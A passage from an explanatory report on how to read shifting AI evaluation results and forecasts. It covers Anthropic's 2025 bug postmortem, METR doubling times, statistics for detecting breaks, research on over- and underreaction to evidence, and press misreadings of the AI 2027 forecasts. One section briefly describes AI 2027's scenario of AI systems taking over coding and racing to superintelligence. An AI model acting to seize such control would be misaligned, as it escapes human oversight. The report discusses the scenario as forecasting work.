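Two years later, users complained about Anthropic's Claude models, and this time real faults were the cause. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs from August and early September of that year. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another disrupted the choice of words, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. The third involved a compiler, a program that translates code for computer chips, and sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word.

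Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, the evaluations were noisy, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users encountered the problem.

The routing bug shows how an average can hide such a fault. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company balanced traffic. Suppose that an affected request was 10 points less likely to get a correct answer. (Anthropic published no such figure.) The formula for the number of questions in a paired comparison, with 19% of answers changing as in the 500-question example, then gives:

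| What the evaluator tests | Fall in average score | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% affected | 0.08 points | 2.3 million |
| All traffic, 16% affected | 1.6 points | 5,800 |
| Only the affected servers | 10 points | 140 |

No practical test of all traffic would have found the bug in its first weeks, but a modest test of each kind of server could have found it quickly. The bug was also easier for some users to notice because routing was "sticky", meaning that later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server. As a result, a few people had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

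Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers actually use. It also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. User complaints are a poor measure of the size of a decline, since people who expect a decline are more likely to notice bad answers. But a rise in complaints is a good reason to test more closely, even when the average score is steady.

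### Doubling times and where they start

A series of different models raises another question, which is whether the pace of progress has changed. The best-known measure of pace is the doubling time of METR's time horizon. An analyst plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon, reported that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting dates, using its new tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, using another new set of tasks.

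UK AISI makes similar estimates for computer security tasks. It first estimated a doubling time of 8 months and later shortened this to 4.7 months. Its *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (2026) then reported that new models' results were above both trends.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 paper | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
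| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR, November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |
| UK AISI, first estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AISI, second estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

METR's last figure, from November 2026, implies progress almost twice as fast as its first, from March 2025, but much of the difference comes from the starting date of the trend line. A line from 2019 includes several slow early years that a line from 2024 leaves out. METR's old tasks had already given a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, almost the same as the November figure. Taken alone, the November figure is therefore no evidence of a further speed-up in 2026.

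The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. The January change of tasks shortened it from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. These changes are as large as many that commentators attribute to new training methods.

Later starting dates also leave fewer models for estimating the trend. METR's January suite had only 11 record-setting models, and its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of 5 to 11 times a year. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure. It also warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it skips some releases.

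Some errors in the horizons don't affect the doubling time. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, but the horizons still double at the same rate. This is why ErnestScribbler found steady doubling times, even though a systematic error in human task times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger programmers for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

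### One surprising model

Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to break the trend in February 2026. It came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, and METR now estimates the newer model's horizon at about 12 hours. The expected horizon was about 6.5 hours if horizons doubled every 196 days, or about 7.5 hours if they doubled every 131 days.

Both expectations lie within the new model's 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. A single model's result near the ceiling of a test is therefore very weak evidence about whether the trend has changed.

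A forecast made before the results were known gives a fairer test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews predictions Cotra made that January, shortly before joining METR's staff. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40, because the recent doubling time might have been shorter. By March, Cotra thought these forecasts were much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

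### Break dates chosen after the fact

A break is a date when a trend changes slope or jumps to a new level. Analysts usually look for breaks after seeing the chart, which makes chance patterns look like evidence of a break.

Suppose that progress is steady, and an analyst has a list of 20 gains between successive record-setting models and wants to know whether the later gains are larger than the earlier ones. If the analyst fixes the dividing date in advance, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the analyst tries every date that leaves at least three gains on each side and reports the most striking result, the probability of a false alarm rises to about 25%. To bring it back to 5%, the analyst must raise the threshold from about 2 standard errors to about 2.7.

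A longer series offers more possible dates for a shift. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives thresholds that account for searching among those dates. When an analyst searches the middle 70% of a long series for a change in one quantity, the threshold is about 3 standard errors. An analyst who chooses the starting date for a doubling time after seeing where the curve steepens is doing the same kind of search.

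Tying the date to a known event reduces this freedom. The obvious event for AI is the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether these models brought faster progress on four measures: Epoch AI's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems.

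Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and used them to predict later results. It then added one more result to the early part and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI judged them mainly by their average error over the next six months.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held for four ways of preparing the data. One of these gave every day equal weight, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

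Testing curves on later results helps rule out those that merely fit the past, but it protects less well against hindsight, because the people who chose the curves had already seen the whole history. Epoch AI also calls its comparison approximate, not a formal statistical test, and several other accelerating curves predicted the later results nearly as well. The evidence for some speed-up around 2024 is good, but the new rate is uncertain.

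WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America describes the same limit in METR's November results, which show continued exponential gains on some checkable tasks but weaker performance on work that needs judgement.

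### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

The reasoning models came out too early to show whether growth sped up further in 2026. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already put METR's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Evidence of a further speed-up in 2026 would have to show growth faster than this recent pace, not just faster than the average since 2019.

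Epoch AI's index is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. It has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A rise of about five points on the index has accompanied each doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so these rates correspond to doubling times of about 4.3 and 3.7 months. The difference is small, given that the rates come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

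The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that results from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model that spring, with the same rate of progress before and after, but he argues that results from the internal models rule this out.

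A one-time jump and a faster rate of progress have different consequences for forecasts. If a model arrives six months early and progress then continues at the old pace, forecasts for later models move six months earlier. If the pace doubles, the gap between the old and new forecasts grows every year. A few results after the jump can't reliably distinguish the two, and UK AISI's above-trend results have the same problem. Unreleased models would help, but outsiders can't check them.

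The comparison period also matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent speed-up is a return to normal. A developer that starts behind its rivals can also improve quickly by catching up, while the best models overall keep improving at the same pace.

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, a graph of its models' log-perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts unseen text after its initial training, before developers train it further to reason or follow instructions. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a clear improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

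The graph appears to show a break at the start of 2026, but the philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits it had little unseen text for the test. Even if the break is real, it concerns only initial training. Models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while this measure hardly moved, so it's a poor guide to the overall pace of progress. On the public evidence, a second speed-up in 2026 is plausible but unproven.

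### OpenAI's own tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks that the charts themselves mislead. He uses records of work researchers at OpenAI and Google gave to AI agents. He estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Converting Epoch AI's index into METR horizons gives estimates 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

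A gap in level was to be expected, because METR's human testers usually come to a task with little background, and an expert who already knows the project may finish it up to ten times as fast. But the gap Naam found is several times larger than that, which suggests that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of everyday research tasks that agents can complete reliably. Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Only this second claim bears on the pace of progress, because a constant gap would not change the doubling time.

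OpenAI's first report on these records, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covered January to July. An AI system estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases with an uncertain outcome, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has a longer series, with an updated method, and these estimates of success without help:

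| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages can fit very different growth rates. Suppose typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and success follows METR's curve. If the curve's slope differs between the two months, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every 5 months, but the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, doubling about every 19 months. If the slope is the same in both months, both horizons double every 3.5 months.

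The 80% figures are especially uncertain because the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Still, the calculation shows how agents could improve quickly on long tasks while the length of task they complete reliably hardly changed. The slow growth Naam reports at 80% therefore doesn't contradict rapid growth at 50%. His comparison also covers only four months, in which a trend with a four-month doubling time would double once.

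As the models improved, researchers may also have given them different tasks, and OpenAI warns that its success rates depend partly on the mix. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers moved from an equal mix of these two to 30% monitoring and 70% coding, the average would fall from 52% to 41% with no change in the agents. To separate changes in the agents from changes in the mix, OpenAI could recalculate each month's average with a fixed mix of task types, or give a new model a sample of the tasks that researchers assigned in March.

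## Why do people react too much or too little?

Statistics can show how strong the evidence for a change in results is, but readers still have to decide how far to change their minds. They overreact if they conclude too much from a result and underreact if they conclude too little. How far they change their minds doesn't by itself show which they have done, because strong evidence can justify a large change and weak evidence hardly any.

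### The Bayesian benchmark

Researchers judge reactions against the belief that Bayes' rule gives, which is easiest to calculate in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the 500-question example, the score rose by 3 points. For simplicity, assume the update either changed nothing or raised the model's true score by 5 points, which the safety board had declared material. The observed rise is slightly closer to 5 than to 0. With a paired standard error of 1.9 points, a true 5-point improvement makes this result 1.94 times as likely as no change does.

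If the board gave a material rise a 20% chance before the test, its odds were 1 to 4. They should now be 1.94 to 4, a probability of 33%. A member who jumps from 20% to 60% has overreacted, and one who moves only to 22% has underreacted. A member who began at 50% should now be at 66%, so two people can read the same result correctly and still disagree.

The correct likelihood ratio is rarely known in real life, so experimenters use coins, cards and coloured balls, for which they can calculate the right answer exactly.

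### Large effects in small samples

In some early experiments, people revised their beliefs too slowly, while in others they drew bold conclusions from a few cases. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) attributes this difference to people paying too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, and too little to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. Most of the experiments that found slow revision used large samples, while most of those that found bold conclusions used small ones.

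Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, illustrate the idea with a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time. The task is to judge which side. Each head multiplies the odds of a bias towards heads by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between heads and tails matters:

| Result | Share of heads | Heads minus tails | Probability that the bias is towards heads |
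|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads in 5 tosses | 80% | 3 | 93% |
| 32 heads in 60 tosses | 53% | 4 | 97% |

The second result is better evidence, but people find the first more convincing.

Readers of evaluations could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one model's score rises from 40% to 60% on a test of 20 tasks, and another's rises from 62% to 66% on a test of 2,000 questions. If each version answered a separate sample, the 20-point rise is 1.3 standard errors from zero and the 4-point rise is 2.6, so the evidence for the smaller rise is stronger. Readers may still trust the larger rise more because it would matter more if it were real.

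### One blue ball

Massey and Wu extended this idea to situations that may change without warning, such as a market that turns from growth to decline. In their first experiment, a computer drew balls from an urn with mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. The 40 subjects, recruited at the University of Chicago, saw the balls one at a time and estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch, which was enough to calculate the correct probability.

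How much a blue ball should change the estimate depends on the chance of a switch and how much the urns differ. If the chance of a switch is 2% per draw, and the urns contain 40% and 60% blue balls, the first blue ball should raise the probability of a switch only from 2% to 3%. If the chance is 20%, and the urns contain 10% and 90% blue balls, it should raise the probability from 20% to 69%.

Massey and Wu found that people focus on the ball drawn and neglect the system that produced it, so their answers differ too little between settings. They are most likely to overreact when change is rare and the signals are noisy, and to underreact when change is common and the signals are precise. This pattern appeared in all three experiments, including one in which subjects predicted the next ball instead of stating a probability. People who overreacted in every setting would still fit the pattern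 if they overreacted more in the stable, noisy ones.

Weekly checks of a pinned model with a noisy test resemble the first case, because the model rarely changes and most low scores are due to chance. Paired comparisons of a frequently updated live service resemble the second. An evaluator who reacts to both in the same way will report declines in the pinned model that never happened, or respond too slowly to real changes in the live service.

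### Weak signals and strong signals

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested whether the total force of the evidence, measured by the likelihood ratio, determines whether people overreact or underreact. They noted that a survey of 21 earlier papers with a similar design included no signal weak enough to justify less than 60% confidence in someone who started at 50%. The survey's conclusion that people mostly underreact therefore came from fairly strong signals.

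Their first experiment had 500 online participants. A computer chose one of two decks at random, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and showed the participant a single card. The participant then stated the probability that it came from each deck. If diamonds made up 55% of one deck and 45% of the other, a participant who saw a diamond should have been 55% confident that it came from the deck with more diamonds. The decks contained 337 or 1,665 cards, to make the exact proportions hard to calculate.

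Almost everyone changed their mind in the right direction, but they didn't distinguish enough between weak and strong signals. If signal strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average response fits a simple formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Converting this back to probabilities gives typical answers for someone who starts at 50%:

| Correct answer | Typical answer | Perceived strength ÷ true strength |
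|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

For someone who starts at 50% confidence, the 3-point rise in the running example justifies moving to 66%. People like these participants would judge that rise almost correctly, but they would react far too little to a result that justified 90%.

The underreaction to strong signals is much larger, in percentage points, than the overreaction to weak ones. But weak signals are common, and small overreactions to them can add up to large swings in belief. Overreacting can also waste money. A 2023 draft by Augenblick and colleagues describes another part of the experiment, in which participants could buy signals before answering. They bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. An organisation with the same habit would commission many small tests when it needed a few large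 ones.

The economists' explanation is that people usually know which way the evidence points but are unsure how much to change their beliefs. They roughly estimate its strength and pull that estimate towards a middling value, so they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Consistent with this, the errors were smaller among participants who had more practice at the task and among those who did better on a short test of careful reasoning.

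Under this explanation, the pattern should also fail when people don't know which way the evidence points, because they would shade their reaction towards no change and so underreact. A safety board may be in this position when a score rises just after the evaluator changed the harness. The pattern may also fail when evidence differs in several ways at once. In the model presented in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people who neglect one feature of a signal overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but neglecting several features can undo this.

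Piccione and Rubinstein argue in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people also don't recognise how strong two weak signals of a rare event can be together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and two independent tests each give a result that is 20 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. Either result alone raises the probability to only 17%, but together they raise it to 80%. A board that averaged the two assessments would stay at 17%.

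### Does the pattern hold outside the laboratory?

Card decks are artificial, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game unfolded. A first-quarter basket is much weaker evidence of who will win than a fourth-quarter one. The fans overreacted to baskets early in the game, then began to underreact in the third quarter.

The economists then studied people with money at stake, using bets on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Option prices show how likely traders think the index is to reach various levels by a given date. The implied beliefs moved too much when that date was far off and daily news was weak evidence about the outcome. In the last two weeks, when news was more informative, they moved too little or about the right amount.

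Nobody knows the correct belief about a share index on a particular day, so the economists tested for these errors using a method that doesn't require it.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a rational person who keeps changing their mind must be learning something. On average, their uncertainty should therefore fall by as much as their beliefs move. For a belief p in a yes-or-no question, written as a fraction:

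movement = sum of (new p − old p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% or 100%.

Suppose a forecaster estimates every month whether any model will pass half the tasks in a certain evaluation by the end of the year, and a model eventually does. (The series is invented.)

| Change in belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
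| 50% to 70% | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 70% to 40% | 0.0900 | −0.0300 |
| 40% to 65% | 0.0625 | 0.0125 |
| 65% to 35% | 0.0900 | 0 |
| 35% to 60% | 0.0625 | −0.0125 |
| 60% to 100% | 0.1600 | 0.2400 |
| Total | 0.5050 | 0.2500 |

The forecaster's belief moved about twice as much as it should on average. A colleague whose belief went from 50% to 55%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% has a total movement of 0.045, which is less than it should be on average.

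The test works because rational people can't predict the direction of their own next change of mind. Anyone who expects to be less confident next month should be less confident now. Excess movement appears when beliefs keep drifting back towards 50%, as the first forecaster's did after reaching 70%.

A single series is weak evidence of excess movement, however. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% would have total movement above 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and they believe the true cutoff is nearer 1.3. The first forecaster's 0.505 is well below both figures and could reflect an eventful year. If total movement varied between series as much as rational updating allows, it would take about 19 independent series with this average to show excess movement at the 5% level.

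Too little movement is even harder to prove from one series. Suppose a forecaster is predicting whether an accident will happen before a deadline, and it could happen in any month. Each month without an accident should slightly raise the probability that none will happen. If the deadline passes without one, the forecaster's belief will have risen to 100% through small, rational updates, with almost no movement.

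The test also requires forecasts to be stated as probabilities. A forecast in hours, such as an estimate of a model's time horizon, can change a lot without the forecaster being irrational, because the changes may be small compared with the range of possible outcomes. An organisation that wants to check its forecasters this way should ask them for the probability that the horizon will exceed a certain number of hours.

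Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, so this may be a lasting personal habit. In a sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal on average, once the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. This is compatible with the later finding of early overreaction and late underreaction in sports betting, because the two errors can cancel in an average.

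### Weather forecasts that disagree

Organisations that publish forecasts also have to consider how the public will react to changes. Weather forecasters sometimes hold back an update because they fear the public will lose trust in them if they seem inconsistent. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, compared the loss of trust from inconsistent forecasts with the loss from inaccurate ones.

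They ran three experiments with a total of 692 students at the University of Washington. The students advised schools whether to close on Wednesday because of snow, using one forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. Closing cost 2 points, and staying open cost 6 if at least six inches fell. In half of the main trials the two forecasts agreed, and in half they differed. Independently of this, Tuesday's forecast was exactly right half the time and two inches off otherwise, always on the wrong side of the six-inch threshold. After learning how much snow had fallen, the students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale:

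| Forecasts | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, Tuesday's right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Differed, Tuesday's right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Agreed, Tuesday's wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Differed, Tuesday's wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Inconsistency and inaccuracy both reduced trust, and inaccuracy reduced it more in every experiment. The two middle rows compare a forecaster who changes a forecast to get it right with one who keeps a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Students trusted the changed forecast more, but in the third experiment the gap was only 0.10, small enough to be chance. That was also the only experiment in which every inconsistency crossed the six-inch threshold, as every error did. In the first two, some inconsistencies were smaller or didn't affect the decision, so those experiments probably understate how much inconsistency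 reduces trust.

Inconsistent forecasts also affected the students' decisions. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, 23% advised closing if Monday's forecast had been different, compared with 9% if it had been the same. When Tuesday's forecast was seven inches, inconsistency reduced closures slightly, from 95% to 91%. Both shifts make sense for people who take disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The extra caution at four inches was also good strategy, because half of those forecasts were followed by at least six inches of snow. Students lost an average of 3 points by staying open and 2 by closing.

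The students treated the newer forecast as a replacement for the older one instead of averaging the two. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by 0.83 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by only 0.11. Readers should treat a revision of an evaluation result in much the same way.

### Should forecasters smooth their updates?

Smoothing means publishing a change in small steps, or delaying it, so that successive forecasts look consistent. The best argument for it is that inconsistency reduced trust in all three experiments, even before the students knew the outcome. Burgeno and Joslyn also cite evidence that people regard consistency as a sign of skill and expect a forecast that has just risen to rise again. A large update could therefore lead some readers to wrongly expect another change in the same direction. This seems to be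 a minor problem, since no more than 12% of the students' estimates in the first and third experiments continued the direction of the change. Frequent changes are also a practical burden on an organisation that has to reopen a decision each time.

The case against smoothing is that it withholds information from people who need it. In October 2016, forecasters warned of destructive winds in western Washington. By late Friday the danger was clearly falling, but they didn't immediately downgrade Saturday's forecast because they wanted to keep it consistent to preserve trust. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country accused the forecasters of exaggeration. They may have lost more trust by waiting.

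Suppose a forecaster's real estimate of some risk jumps from 20% to 60%, but the forecaster raises the published figure by only 10 points a month. For three months, people rely on a figure that the forecaster knows is too low. Anyone who notices the habit can predict the next revision, so the published figure also fails Mankiw and Shapiro's test for a good first estimate. The experiments understate this harm because the consistent and inconsistent forecasts in them were equally accurate. In practice, a forecaster who ignores new information to stay consistent will usually be less accurate.

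Averaging several runs of an unchanged model makes its published scores steadier, as smoothing does, but it also makes them more accurate. The published figure should be the forecaster's best current estimate, whether that makes the series smooth or jumpy. On present evidence, smoothing increases trust too little to justify publishing anything else.

This applies to estimates more clearly than to advice. Burgeno and Joslyn point to evidence that conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina led some people to take the danger less seriously and stay. They suggest that people may tolerate inconsistent predictions better than inconsistent advice. A safety agency could therefore update its risk estimate whenever the evidence changes, but keep its advice the same until the estimate crosses a threshold announced in advance.

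### From students to officials

None of these experiments tested people who read AI evaluations, such as officials or executives. Most of the subjects were students or online volunteers, and the snow forecasts differed by two inches or less. Burgeno and Joslyn call for tests with larger differences and in other fields.

The tendency to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones is the finding most likely to apply to officials, because it also appears in markets where experienced people risk their own money. Experience may make the errors smaller, but evidence from options suggests it doesn't remove them. The snow experiments are a weaker guide to officials because the students knew each forecaster only as a name on a screen. A safety board often sees the same developer's results for years and can ask why a figure changed.

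The kind of judgement may matter as much as the person's expertise. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that underreaction is more common in experiments where people infer the present state of something, and overreaction is more common in surveys of economic and financial forecasts. Overreaction is also more common in longer-range forecasts. Officials who read evaluations make both kinds of judgement, so they may underreact to strong evidence that a model is dangerous now and overreact to a single result when they predict what models will do in three years. This is a reasonable guess, but it still needs testing on officials.

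A board can easily gather some of this evidence by asking its members to write down a probability before and after each result. In the running example, a member who moved from 20% to 50% would have multiplied the odds by 4, when the result justified multiplying them by only 1.94. On the logarithmic scale, that reaction is about twice as strong as it should be.

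## How have revised AI results been misread?

Readers of revised forecasts and evaluation results tend to make four mistakes. They compare two different statistics, such as a most likely date and a median. They quote an estimate without its interval. They treat a better measurement as a change in the AI models. And when a test detects no change, they conclude there was none. Well-known examples involve the AI Futures Project's forecasts, METR's time-horizon chart and OpenAI's GPT-5.

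### A forecast that seemed to slip by more than three years

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI systems take over all coding and then advance to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

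The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

Modes and medians usually differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 24% in 2027, 19% in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster also gives a 76% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

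In December 2025 the project released a new forecasting model, and the press reported its later dates. The Irish Examiner carried the Guardian's report as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the one for superintelligence to 2034. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* described 2027 as the scenario's central estimate, which blurs the distinction between the mode and the median.

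According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Washington Post mistakenly compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The Post, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror also compared the old mode with a third statistic, the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ from the median of many simulations. For example, if a project has two stages, each with an exponentially distributed length and a median of one year, the medians add up to two years, but the median total is about 2.4 years.

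The project's graph treats a forecast for a named year as the middle of that year. On that convention, the delays were:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode with Kokotajlo's new AGI median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's AGI median both times | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's AGI median both times | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |

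The newspapers were right that the forecasts had lengthened a lot. But mixing the statistics made the delay in the forecast by Kokotajlo, who was in the headlines, look like three and a half years when it was two and a half.

Several newspapers also mistook the dates on the project's website, which were based on Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was late 2029, not the early 2030s. An automated coder here means AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's median moved from 2030, for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, to early 2032 for the automated coder. Because the earlier milestone was stronger, his true delay was a little longer than the year and a half or so between those dates, but still much shorter than the gap between 2027 and 2032.

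Kokotajlo and his coauthors accept part of the blame. They call the comparison wrong "but tricky", because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode "very prominently". Readers remembered the old mode because it was in the scenario's title. In the clarification, the forecasters are defending their own record, but they quote their statements from the time. In February 2025, for instance, Kokotajlo wrote that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028.

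### Slower than the scenario, or slower than the forecast?

Capacity also correctly reported that Kokotajlo had acknowledged AI was developing more slowly than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they later raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

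Kokotajlo's median was later than the scenario, so he had thought from the start that events would probably move more slowly, and progress could be slower than in the scenario without being slower than he had forecast.

Not all the later dates came from slower progress. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the forecasting model. He moved it to 2035 that November because of early results from the new model. A corrected calculation is a good reason to change a forecast, but a reader who sees only the dates may think AI progress has slowed.

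### The same milestone through 2026

Three months after the headlines, the forecasts started moving back. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their AGI medians forward by about a year and a half:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
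| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Their August forecasts were only slightly earlier. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a range that covers their different views. Kokotajlo had expected AGI the soonest of them. If he is still near the top of that range, his median is now earlier than it was when *AI 2027* came out.

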